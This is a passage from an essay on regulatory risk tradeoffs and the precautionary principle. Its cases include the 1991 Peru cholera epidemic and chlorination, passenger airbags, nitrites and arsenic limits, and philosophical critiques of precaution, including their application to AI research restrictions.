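Chlorine kills the bacteria that cause cholera, but it also reacts with decaying organic matter in water to form trihalomethanes, which may cause cancer. In January 1991, cholera returned to South America after nearly a century. It broke out in Peru, which reported almost 320,000 cases by the end of the year. In November 1991, *Nature* reported that officials in Peru had misjudged the two risks.

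The story soon became a standard argument against precaution. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rachel's Folly* gives the usual version, in which water officials in Lima stopped chlorinating many wells because EPA studies had linked trihalomethanes to cancer. One study had estimated up to 700 additional cancer cases. American opponents of stricter limits on chlorination by-products also used the epidemic as a warning. *Dirty Water*, a 1996 Reason article opposing such a rule, quotes a Florida health official who compared cutting back chlorination to grounding airplanes because parts might fall off.

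In *The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru* (2005), Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant investigated the claim. They reviewed investigations from the cities of Trujillo and Iquitos and interviewed leading Peruvian researchers on infectious disease. They found no decision to stop chlorinating because of by-products, and few water systems outside Lima had been chlorinating much before the epidemic. Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant blamed the epidemic on poor sanitation, inadequate treatment, and sewage that mixed with drinking water.

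Tickner criticized the tradeoff literature, but Peruvian doctors with no part in that dispute describe similar conditions before the epidemic. Carlos Seas and Eduardo Gotuzzo write in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks* that only about half of Peru's urban population received treated water in 1991, and that cities treated less than 10% of their sewage. Water often ran for only part of the day, and many households had illegal connections to the pipes.

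The geography does not fit the usual story either. The epidemic began almost simultaneously in three cities on the northern coast, but the usual story is about wells in Lima. In Trujillo, about 570 kilometers from the capital, contaminated city water was the main route of infection. Within a year, cholera had reached almost every country in Latin America.

In *Detractors Continue to Challenge Chlorination as a Safe Water Solution* (2010), Fred Reiff, who worked on the epidemic for the Pan American Health Organization, argues from his own experience in the region that fear of by-products played a part. The article came from the chlorine industry, but his account could still be accurate. Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant also acknowledge that people raised concerns about by-products. Some local officials may well have resisted chlorination for this reason, which would have made the epidemic worse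 in their towns, but that would not explain an epidemic in cities where chlorination had always been limited.

The tradeoff between cancer and infection is still real. Seas and Gotuzzo report that transmission stopped in the few areas that could treat and chlorinate their water, so a government that banned chlorine could expect many deaths. The evidence from Peru contradicts only the claim that such a precaution caused this epidemic.

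### Counting the good side effects

Even a confirmed countervailing risk is only part of a rule's side effects. Rascoff and Revesz consider the method itself flawed because scholars defined their subject as the risks that rules create, and so neglected co-benefits. They see no reason why good side effects should be rarer than bad ones. Doctors first used aspirin against pain and fever, for example, and later found that it also helps prevent heart attacks. Similarly, limits on greenhouse gases will probably also reduce ordinary air pollution.

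Leaving out a rule's other benefits can reverse the conclusion about whether it does more harm than good. The imaginary ban that prevented 100 deaths a year and caused 130 through a substitute did more harm than good. If it also prevented 50 deaths a year from some other cause, it would save a net 20 lives a year.

Graham and Wiener repeated in the 2008 exchange that analysts must count both harms and co-benefits. Lofstedt and Schlag accept this reply but concede that the critics were partly right, because the case studies in *Risk vs. Risk* concentrated on harms. They also defend that emphasis, arguing that officials who want a rule will advertise its co-benefits themselves, so outside researchers are more useful if they look for the harms. This defense holds only if agencies notice the co-benefits, and agencies with narrow missions may not.

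Rascoff and Revesz want agencies to analyze co-benefits when they first draft a rule, before outside reviewers start listing its harms. Nothing in Graham and Wiener's approach conflicts with that, so the dispute is over in principle. But the lists of examples in the older literature are still lopsided, so they are not a sound basis for estimating whether side effects make regulation better or worse overall.

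### Four tests for a claimed tradeoff

To tell whether a rule caused a harm, an analyst should first confirm that somebody adopted the rule, then check whether the harm appeared where and when the rule applied. The story about Peru fails the first test. In England, by contrast, regulators did adopt a rule in 2001 that required surgeons to remove tonsils with single-use instruments, in case reused ones spread the human form of mad cow disease. Lofstedt and Schlag report several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death while the rule was in force. Regulators withdrew it in less than a year. They had proof that the new instruments were harming patients, whereas the danger from the old ones was theoretical.

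**Compared with what?** Wiener applied this test to one of his own examples, the workers who clean up toxic waste. Their countervailing risk is only the danger beyond what they would have faced in other jobs. Suppose that cleanup work kills 20 per 100,000 workers a year and their other likely jobs kill 15. The rule then adds 5 deaths per 100,000, a quarter of the apparent number. Wiener also noted that these workers may accept the danger more willingly than people who live beside the waste, and may be paid for it.

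A real side effect can be small compared with the benefit. By early 1997, according to federal figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. That is about 79 people saved for each death on the driver's side but only 5 on the passenger side, so the passenger side needed attention much more urgently.

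**Could the rule be adjusted to avoid the side effect?** If so, the side effect is a reason to change the rule, but only a weak reason to abandon it. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered but rejected a ban on nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism but can form carcinogens. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which makes carcinogens less likely to form. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these carcinogens. By the late 1990s, cured meat contained about a fifth as much nitrite as it had 20 years earlier and was still protected against botulism.

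## Weighing the two risks and looking for an option that lowers both

Once an analyst has confirmed that a rule would raise another risk, the regulator must decide how much of that risk to accept. The regulator cannot decide this from the size of one risk alone. In the 1980 benzene case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from gasoline vapors might well be. Wiener thinks Stevens was wrong to judge the risks by their size. People with brain tumors accept very dangerous surgery, but few would put up with even mild nausea from a headache pill. Similarly, a society may reasonably live with a large risk if every way of reducing it would do more harm, and remove a tiny one if doing so has no side effects.

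### What a regulator should maximize

Wiener's aim of maximizing ΔTR − ΔCR, the net reduction in risk, can be extended to include a rule's other effects. The best option then has the highest value of

ΔTR + co-benefits − ΔCR − cost

Cost here means what society gives up to comply with the regulation. All four terms have to be in the same unit, usually money. Wiener's rule for when to stop analyzing still applies.

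A popular alternative is to require that a rule do more good than harm. This excludes the worst rules, but it doesn't help an agency choose among several that pass. It can also make a small but decisive side effect look unimportant. If a rule brings $1 billion in benefits and costs $950 million, a side effect that does $60 million in harm turns a net gain into a net loss, although it equals only 6% of the benefits.

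### An invented example

Suppose a country is considering banning a flame retardant in sofas and mattresses. The chemical slows fires but causes cancer in some people who live with the furniture. The numbers in this example are invented.

A full ban would prevent 100 cancer deaths a year and, as a co-benefit, 10 deaths from kidney disease among the workers who make the chemical, but 40 more people a year would die in fires. A partial ban would let manufacturers keep using the chemical in mattresses, where most of the deadly fires start. It would prevent 80 cancer deaths and 8 kidney disease deaths among workers each year, but 10 more people would die in fires.

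| | Full ban | Partial ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths prevented | 100 | 80 |
| Workers' deaths prevented | 10 | 8 |
| Fire deaths caused | 40 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 70 | 78 |
| Net life-years saved | −200 | 610 |

A regulator who followed "do no harm" would reject both bans, because each causes some fire deaths, and would miss the chance to save 78 people a year. A regulator who followed "ignore side effects" would choose the full ban, because it prevents the most cancer, but would save 8 fewer people a year than the partial ban would.

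The last row of the table takes age into account. Suppose each cancer victim loses 10 years of life, each worker 20, and each fire victim 35, because many of them are children. The full ban then gains 1,200 life-years and loses 1,400, so it is worse than doing nothing. The partial ban gains 960 and loses 350.

None of these figures would be known exactly. Suppose the full ban might prevent 30 to 200 cancer deaths and cause 20 to 60 fire deaths, and the partial ban's effects change in proportion. The full ban's result would then range from a loss of 1,600 life-years to a gain of 1,500, and the partial ban's from a loss of 125 to a gain of 1,585. These extremes are unlikely because each requires both estimates to be at their worst or both at their best.

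The regulator can also calculate the break-even value, the number of prevented cancer deaths at which the ranking of the options changes. If the full ban causes 40 fire deaths, it is better than doing nothing only if it prevents more than 120 cancer deaths. That is close to the central estimate of 100, so the regulator could not be confident which is better. But the full ban would have to prevent more than 505 cancer deaths to save more life-years than the partial ban. Even if it caused only 20 fire deaths, it would have to prevent about 243 cancer deaths, which is still above the top of the estimated range.

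A regulator who counts life-years can therefore choose the partial ban without waiting for better cancer data. One who counts lives would prefer the full ban if it prevented more than 140 cancer deaths. That number is well within the range, so a better cancer study might be worth paying for if the regulator counts lives.

### What one number hides

The choice between counting lives and counting life-years is a moral one. Counting lives gives equal weight to the deaths of an 80-year-old and a child, while counting life-years gives the child's death much more weight. Wiener lists other differences that a single total can hide, including how severe the harm is, when it happens, how certain it is and who suffers it.

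Severity can matter even when both harms are deaths. In one survey that Wiener cites, people preferred death from an acute injury to death from cancer by a factor of about two. If the regulator gives double weight to each life-year lost to cancer, the full ban goes from a loss of 200 life-years to a gain of 800. The partial ban is still better, with a gain of 1,410.

Timing, by contrast, counts against a ban. Suppose the cancers take 20 years to develop, while the extra fire deaths begin soon after the ban. Agencies often discount later benefits, and at 3% a year, a life-year saved in 20 years counts for about 0.55 of one saved today. The full ban's loss then grows to about 650 life-years, while the partial ban still gains about 250.

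The evidence for the two harms may also differ in quality, since fire departments count deaths, whereas an estimate of cancer deaths may depend on experiments with rats. An agency that responded by using the high estimate of 200 for cancer and the middle estimate of 40 for fires would conclude that the full ban saved 800 life-years. Wiener wants agencies to treat uncertainty the same way for both harms.

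An analyst can weight the two risks by their severity, timing and uncertainty. It is harder to find a weight for the fact that a rule harms people who did not choose the risk and gain nothing from the protection.

### Harming some people to protect others

The first passenger-side airbags raised this problem. By November 1997, according to the federal figures in Wiener's 1998 article, they had saved 332 passengers and killed 52, of whom 49 were children. That is about six people saved for each one killed. The ratio is less favorable in life-years, but airbags still saved more life-years than were lost. If each child lost 70 years, the 49 deaths add up to about 3,400 lost life-years, and the people saved would need to gain only about ten years each to make up for them.

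NHTSA, which issued the airbag rule, called this a "serious dilemma". Its head at the time, Ricardo Martinez, a physician, later recalled that his priority was "to do no harm".

Many people think a government may not kill some people to save others, even if it saves more. The philosopher John Rawls listed not harming others among the duties everyone owes to everyone else. A similar standard in economics, named after Vilfredo Pareto, requires that a change leave nobody worse off unless the losers are compensated, and no payment can compensate a child who has died.

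One could reply that the families took the risk themselves. A CDC review covered 32 children killed by passenger airbags through November 1996.

Of these children, 21 were unrestrained or wrongly restrained, and 9 were in rear-facing infant seats. But adults decided where the children sat and whether they wore a belt, so Wiener calls the children involuntary victims.

Wiener also cites several answers to the objection itself. One is that refusing to harm anyone leaves other people to die, in this case the 332 passengers. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argued in 1995 that people who insist on zero side effects can increase the total harm. The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder denied that justice requires people to impose no risk at all on one another. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out that requiring everyone's consent would protect each person from harm but make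 collective decisions too difficult.

These answers refute an absolute ban on harming people, but not the more modest view that a death caused by a rule is worse than a death the rule fails to prevent. Someone with that view could still have supported the first passenger airbags, unless they thought causing a death was more than about six times as bad as failing to prevent one. Wiener accepts part of this view, since he thinks governments may owe special concern to the involuntary victims of their rules.

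The objection is also stronger in some cases than others. A person who accepts a vaccine usually takes a small risk to avoid a larger one. But a study that Wiener cites found that passenger airbags raised the overall risk of dying for children in the front seat by 21% to 88%. A regulator should therefore check whether each group affected by a rule can expect to benefit, as well as whether the rule's total benefits exceed its total harms.

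### Airbags and the risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener used a diagram to show how a regulator might escape such a choice. One axis measures protection against the target risk, and the other measures protection against the countervailing risk. A curve, the *risk protection frontier*, marks the best combinations society can achieve with its current technology and resources. Moving along the curve increases protection against one risk and reduces protection against the other.

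Wiener illustrated the diagram with airbags. At point A, powerful airbags save many adults and kill some children. At point B, weaker or disconnected airbags kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Point C, beyond the curve, is a "smart" airbag that saves more adults and kills fewer children by adjusting to the crash and the person in the seat. Wiener calls a move to a point like C *risk-superior*.

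In the invented example, a fabric that slowed fires without the chemical would be risk-superior to the full ban, because it would prevent all 100 cancer deaths without adding any fire deaths. The partial ban is not risk-superior to the full ban, because it prevents fewer cancers.

Doctors have made many such moves. In the 1860s the surgeon Joseph Lister began using antiseptics, and the death rate after amputations at one hospital fell from 45% to 15%. But the antiseptics also damaged patients' tissue, and Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones. A risk-superior option can therefore bring new tradeoffs, and developing one costs money.

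The first airbags were so powerful partly because a federal safety test required them to protect an unbelted adult dummy when a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour. In March 1997 NHTSA allowed an easier test so that carmakers could quickly introduce weaker airbags. It expected these to kill 44% fewer children aged 1 to 12, but thought deaths among unbelted adults in frontal crashes might rise by as much as 16%.

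The expected loss for adults mostly did not occur. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) compared deaths in cars certified under the two tests. With the newer airbags, the risk of death in a frontal crash was 45% lower for children in the front seat and about the same for drivers. The estimate for drivers ranged from a 5% decrease to a 4% increase. Unbelted drivers did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

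Carmakers could evidently have made the first airbags much safer for children without a measurable loss of safety for adults. When a regulator seems to face a tradeoff between the safety of two groups, it is worth checking whether a better design is available.

Parents also moved their children to the back seat, where children are safer whether or not the car has a passenger airbag. An industry-funded campaign and new warning labels encouraged this. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, 78% of parents surveyed in 1996 thought it was safe for children aged 8 or younger to ride in front of an airbag, but only 18% thought so in 2002. In crash data from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001.

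Kahane's figures roughly separate the two changes. The original airbags killed 887 children per billion vehicle-years from 1990 to 1997, but only 353 from 1998 to 2003. Because the design was the same, most of that 60% drop probably came from changes in where children sat and whether they wore belts. In cars certified under the new test, the rate from 1998 to 2003 was 62, a further 83% lower.

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 31 children killed by airbags in 1997 and 32 in 1998. The number fell to 21 in 1999, 6 in 2003 and 1 in 2008. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved more than 28,000 people by then.

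The smart airbags that Wiener had recommended appeared in new cars from 2003 to 2006. Most switch off when a child is in the seat. In 2010 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported higher death rates among drivers with these airbags than with the 1998 type. *Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags* (Greenwell, 2013) repeated the comparison using data on about four times as many deaths and found no significant difference for drivers or passengers.

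A risk-superior option can be as simple as telling people to put children in a different seat. In 1998 Wiener treated weaker airbags and rules about where children sit as stopgaps until smarter airbags arrived. But the rate at which airbags killed children fell 93% alongside these two changes, before smart airbags were common.

### Rules designed to be revised

The test with unbelted dummies made sense in 1983, when only 14% of American drivers wore seat belts. By the early 1990s about 60% did, but the test had not changed. Wiener warns that any fixed rule can become outdated as technology, behavior and scientific knowledge change. He and Lori Bennear, a colleague at Duke, recommend *adaptive regulation*, in which an agency plans from the start to monitor, review and revise a rule.

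The balance between two risks can reverse over time. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853, when the disease was common. It made vaccination voluntary again in 1948, because by then smallpox was so rare there that the vaccine was doing more harm than the disease.

An agency has to monitor a rule's side effects as well as its intended benefits. NHTSA investigated individual crashes in which an airbag might have killed someone who would otherwise have survived, and confirmed the first such death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. If it had counted only the lives airbags saved, the results would have looked good every year despite these deaths.

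Several things can trigger a revision:

- a fixed date, such as the reviews that some American standards undergo every 5 or 10 years
- an accident or near miss that a safety board investigates
- a formula that adjusts the rule automatically when a measured quantity changes
- the end of a trial phase, as when an agency approves a drug for a small group of patients and later extends it to others

The break-even values from the original analysis can also serve as triggers for a review. If the central estimate for cancer is right, the full ban in the invented example loses more life-years than it saves once it causes more than 34 fire deaths a year. An agency that adopted the ban could commit to a review if fire deaths rose by more than 34 a year.

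Agencies often fail to carry out such plans. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They think this is partly because governments have often assigned reviews to institutions that do not suit the review's goal, which may be to find out whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn lessons for regulation in general. Ruhl and Fischman (2011) found that federal agencies managing natural resources practiced a diluted version of adaptive management, which they call "a/m-lite". It was closer to improvising when something went wrong than to planned learning.

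Companies may also exploit a rule that responds to data, for example by influencing the numbers that trigger a change. Morgan (2018), in *Some Considerations in The Design of Adaptive Policies*, suggests having "red teams" look for ways to cheat a proposed rule before it takes effect.

Even with an honest review, someone has to keep collecting and analyzing data and deciding whether to change the rule, and companies that invested to meet the old version may lose money. The repeated reversals of American fuel economy standards are expensive for carmakers, who plan new models years in advance. But those reversals mostly followed elections, whereas regulators using an adaptive rule would state beforehand what evidence would lead to a change. Wiener recommends adaptive rules mainly where conditions are likely to change or where research is likely to resolve an important uncertainty.

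Regulators can also learn of a danger too late to prevent much of the harm. Of the 191 children whom NHTSA counted as killed by airbags through 2008, 152 died in 1997 or later, after the agency had identified the danger. Changing the rule did not fix the millions of older cars already on the road. Laboratory tests in the 1970s had shown that an airbag could injure a child close to it, so more attention to those tests might have saved more lives than faster monitoring.

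Harms that take years to develop also make it hard to judge a rule early. In the flame retardant example, an agency would see additional fire deaths within a few years of the ban, but the drop in cancer deaths would take 20 years to appear. A review after five years would show only the harm, and the agency might repeal a good rule. To avoid this, the agency would have to monitor something that changes sooner, such as the amount of the chemical in people's blood.

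The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* advises against adaptive management when there is only one decision to make, when the outcome is irreversible, or when nobody can change the decision later. Wiener makes a similar exception for catastrophes that could end civilization.

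## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

The regulator in the flame retardant example had only a range for the number of cancer deaths a ban would prevent, but that was enough to choose between the options. For a new technology, nobody may be able to give even a range. Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense, for cases where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. They call it "uncertainty" when the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, and "ignorance" when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. A regulator needs at least rough probabilities to estimate ΔTR − ΔCR. Precautionary principles are meant for cases where regulators lack them, so it matters whether regulators can use any version to choose when both options are dangerous.

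### Sunstein's argument, premise by premise

Sunstein's claim that strong precaution forbids every option rests on three premises.

1. Strong precaution forbids any act that might seriously harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. Leaving a hazard unregulated might cause such harm.
3. Regulating it might also cause such harm, because people may lose a benefit or turn to a dangerous substitute.

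It follows that strong precaution forbids both regulating and not regulating, along with any half-measure that carries some of either risk.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the government was deciding whether to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The highest estimate was that more than 100 people a year might die under the old limit. The lowest was that the new limit would save six people a year and cost over $200 million. The head of the EPA also worried that the expense would force some local water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. An official who applied the first premise to both options could neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

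The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of precaution has to reject one of them. Sunstein supports the third partly with deaths from lost income, for which the evidence is weak, but the wells alone would be enough to support it. The first premise is easier to attack. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economist Alan Randall objects that Sunstein lets any risk trigger the principle and assumes that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Randall is right that most official versions require a serious threat, and if only one option poses such a threat, there is no contradiction.

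But Sunstein does not need the second assumption. The strong principle forbids any option that poses a risk of the relevant kind, no matter how much worse the alternative is. It therefore counts the six deaths and the hundred equally, which is a good reason to reject it even where it does give an answer.

Sunstein argues that many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they apply it to a risk they can picture and overlook the opposing risk. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. In experiments, people who had received a coffee mug valued it more highly than people who had not. Similarly, a death caused by a new drug feels like a loss, while the lives the drug would save feel like a gain that nobody has received yet. Plane crashes come to mind more easily than heat waves, and someone who imagines a disaster may forget to ask how likely it is. Many people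 also assume that nature is safe and that danger comes from human intervention.

These habits explain how people can notice only one of the dangers a precaution affects, but the vivid danger they notice may also be the larger one. Sunstein accepts that the principle can do some practical good by drawing attention to dangers that short-sighted officials neglect. He asks regulators to consider the whole range of effects, but does not propose a rule to replace the principle.

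### Clarke on artificial intelligence and other future technologies

In 2005 the philosopher Steve Clarke applied this reasoning to proposals to halt or restrict research on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because such research might lead to a catastrophe. He argued that versions of the principle strong enough to support such restrictions give contradictory advice, and that weaker versions do not support the restrictions.

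Suppose a government adopts the rule that it must stop anything that could conceivably cause a global catastrophe. AI research could conceivably cause one, but so could stopping the research, if an AI system would otherwise have found a way to contain a deadly pandemic. The rule therefore both requires and forbids stopping the research. The weak version of the precautionary principle, that a lack of proof is no excuse for inaction, avoids this problem because a government can follow it whether or not it restricts AI.

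The first half of Clarke's argument is convincing against any rule that a merely conceivable danger can trigger, because someone can always conceive of a danger on the other side. But a principle could require more than a conceivable danger and still guide a government's decisions. Clarke's two groups of versions do not obviously include such a principle, and several philosophers have tried to find one.

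*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a legal approach, arguing that the precautionary principle in international law applies to existential threats from AI because the principle has spread from environmental protection to public health and to dangerous technologies generally. Even if governments have a legal duty of precaution, they still have to determine which action is the cautious one.

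### Choosing the option with the best worst case

One way to decide without probabilities is to follow the *maximin* rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule gives absurd results if used everywhere. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the bad circumstances are very unlikely.

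The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimate would be very insecure.
- The decision-makers care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
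- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The second and third conditions together imply that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable. Buying insurance is an everyday example, because the premium is a small, certain loss, while a fire could ruin an uninsured family. Gardiner thinks that the rule also fits climate change, and that people who disagree about climate policy mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold.

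An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tests the rule when there are risks on both sides. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm land animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment would work, some think the lake will recover by itself, and some think it will die either way. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

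| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, because the worst result is then −12 rather than −17. Hansson considers this the precautionary choice. But the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer a rule called *minimax regret*, which compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. Treating the lake can fall short of that best result by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7, so this rule favors treatment.

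Gardiner's conditions would keep a regulator from applying maximin here because, if the death of the lake is unacceptable, doing nothing does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. The conditions avoid Sunstein's contradiction by ruling out maximin when every option could end unacceptably, which leaves the regulator without advice in those cases.

A break-even calculation, like the one for the flame retardant ban, is more useful. Treatment gains 7 if it works and loses 5 otherwise, so it is better on average if its chance of working is above 5 in 12, or about 42%.

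*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions about the standard cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. Greg Bognar argues that a regulator who treated all outcomes as equally likely and chose the best average result would make the same decisions wherever Gardiner's rule applies, which would make the rule redundant. But equal probabilities are also a guess, and they depend on how the regulator divides up the outcomes. The lake's chance of recovery rises from one in three to two in four if the regulator lists two ways for it to recover instead of one.

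Sunstein objects on practical grounds that maximin directs money towards the hazards people understand least, because a worst-case assumption inflates them most. He also points out that research often turns uncertainty into measurable risk, so learning more may be better than responding to the worst case.

He does see a case for giving bad outcomes some extra weight. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. It also describes how to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes, which would avoid the absurd choice of 7 or 6 over 15 or 5.

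### Requiring a precaution to pass its own test

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to remove the contradiction. He starts from weak precaution. He does not consider it trivial, because it rules out decision methods that require numerical probabilities, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A regulator then has to specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what precaution to take.

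Steel's main requirement, proportionality, has two parts. *Consistency* means that the regulator may not recommend a precaution that the same version of the precautionary principle would also forbid. *Efficiency* means that the regulator should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Steel's method, the regulator first sets a safety target, then chooses the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle gives consistent advice.

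Regulating arsenic in drinking water again carries risks on both sides. Suppose the target is that nobody should drink water with a harmful amount of arsenic, and the standard of evidence is a credible scientific reason to expect harm. Keeping the old limit would fail this test. A strict limit would also fail if there were a credible reason to think it would drive people to contaminated wells. But a strict limit could pass if small water companies got financial help or more time to comply. If several plans passed, the regulator would choose the cheapest. EPA adopted the limit of 10 parts per billion and gave water systems until 2006 to comply, with extensions for some small ones.

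The consistency requirement thus pushes a regulator to look for what Wiener calls a risk-superior option. It is less helpful when there is no such option. The regulator then has to raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two threats meets it, which excludes the threat with less evidence behind it, even if that threat might be far larger. If a proven hazard kills 1,000 people and a merely plausible one could kill a million, a regulator who requires proof will consider only the smaller hazard. Steel would object to a standard so high that it stopped officials from acting on serious threats, but officials may be unable to avoid such a standard and still meet the consistency requirement.

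### Limiting precaution to ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) confine strict precaution to what they call ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. Human extinction is the clearest example. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that are local or recoverable, even large ones. This limit excludes most of Sunstein's examples from strict precaution, because neither six nor a hundred deaths from arsenic would count as ruin.

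They give two main arguments for treating ruin differently. The first is that small chances add up. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each time, the probability of ruin after n times is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of ruin is one in 10,000 each time a risk is taken, the total probability is about 10% after 1,000 times and 63% after 10,000, and it keeps approaching certainty. This argument holds if people keep taking the risk at the same level. But ruin is not certain for a society that takes the risk only once or learns to reduce it. For example, if each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total probability would never exceed about one in 5,000.

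Their second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They add that doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution, because a less reliable model makes ruin harder to rule out.

Taleb and colleagues place nuclear power in small quantities outside the limit, because an accident would be terrible but local and engineers have studied the dangers extensively. They place genetically modified crops within it, because the crops can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and because most people eat foods made from them. In 2014 nearly 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified.

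The potential benefits of modified crops include golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to people who lack it. If ruin is treated as infinitely bad, as the argument requires, the number of children the rice would help makes no difference, because malnutrition is not ruin. The decision then depends on whether the crops could cause ruin, which is disputed. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that eating existing modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would reply that evidence of ruin always comes too late. But they also treat natural variation as having practically no chance of causing ruin, because life has survived it for three billion years. That is a judgment about probability, and a regulator may reasonably ask for a similar one about rice.

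Their rule also faces Sunstein's problem when either choice could lead to ruin. Suppose a spreading fungus threatened the world's staple grains and only a modified crop could resist it. Growing the crop and banning it would both have infinite expected losses, so neither could be ranked above the other. A regulator could choose the option less likely to cause ruin, but would need at least a rough comparison of the two probabilities.

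### Peterson's incoherence theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that precaution conflicts with ordinary standards of rational choice. He divided outcomes into fatal ones, bad enough to call for precaution, and the rest. He assumed that people can say which outcomes are more likely, but cannot give exact probabilities. The more general version of his theorem has four conditions:

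- *Precaution:* if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, choose the other act, provided the two outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- *Archimedes:* if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some decrease in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- *Dominance:* do not prefer an act to another that turns out at least as well in all circumstances.
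- *Total order:* it is possible to rank the acts, and the rankings do not go in circles.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. He found the last three reasonable, so he concluded that precaution could not be a rule for choosing between actions.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the Archimedes condition by comparing two acts. The first has a 25% chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. The second has a 15% chance of gaining 10, 35% of gaining 5, 35% of losing 5 and 15% of losing 10. The second act's smaller chance of the best result exactly balances its smaller chance of the worst, so the two acts are equally good. But if losing 10 counts as fatal, the second act is better under the precaution condition because a fatal outcome is less likely, which contradicts the judgment that the acts are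 equally good.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but rejects its premises. He objects first that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. When companies began to use CFCs, for example, nobody had thought of damage to the ozone layer.

He also objects that the Archimedes condition assumes ordinary gains can make up for any bad outcome. Defenders of precaution put some outcomes in a separate category because they deny this, so it is no surprise that their principle contradicts the condition.

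His last objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Suppose a team can repair a leaking reactor in two ways. With the first, only one accident could kill them, and it has a 10% chance of happening. With the second, any of five accidents could kill them, each with a 4% chance, for a total of 20%. (Boyer-Kassem uses rough likelihoods instead of numbers.) Peterson's condition favors the second method, because 4% is less than 10%, but a cautious person would choose the first.

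The reactor example shows that Peterson described precaution badly, but it does not refute the theorem. If the condition were repaired to add up all the ways an act might be fatal, the example with gains and losses of 10 would still produce a contradiction, because it has only one fatal outcome. The dispute therefore depends on the Archimedes condition. A person who rejects it can be cautious without contradiction, but must accept that no benefit justifies a significant increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a better formulation of precaution would be coherent, but does not supply one.

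The theorem matters less when both options could be fatal, because the regulator can then compare the chances of a fatal outcome without deciding how many ordinary benefits would make up for one.

### Restrict, permit or wait

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) applies a different method to AI. Supporters of the "innovation principle" want regulators to fully consider the innovation that a rule would prevent. Kaivanto argues that weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, because both ask regulators to weigh the losses from restricting something harmless against the losses from permitting something harmful.

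The model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study decisions based on unreliable evidence. It compares the expected costs of the two mistakes:

R = (p₀ × cost of wrongly restricting) ÷ (p₁ × cost of wrongly permitting)

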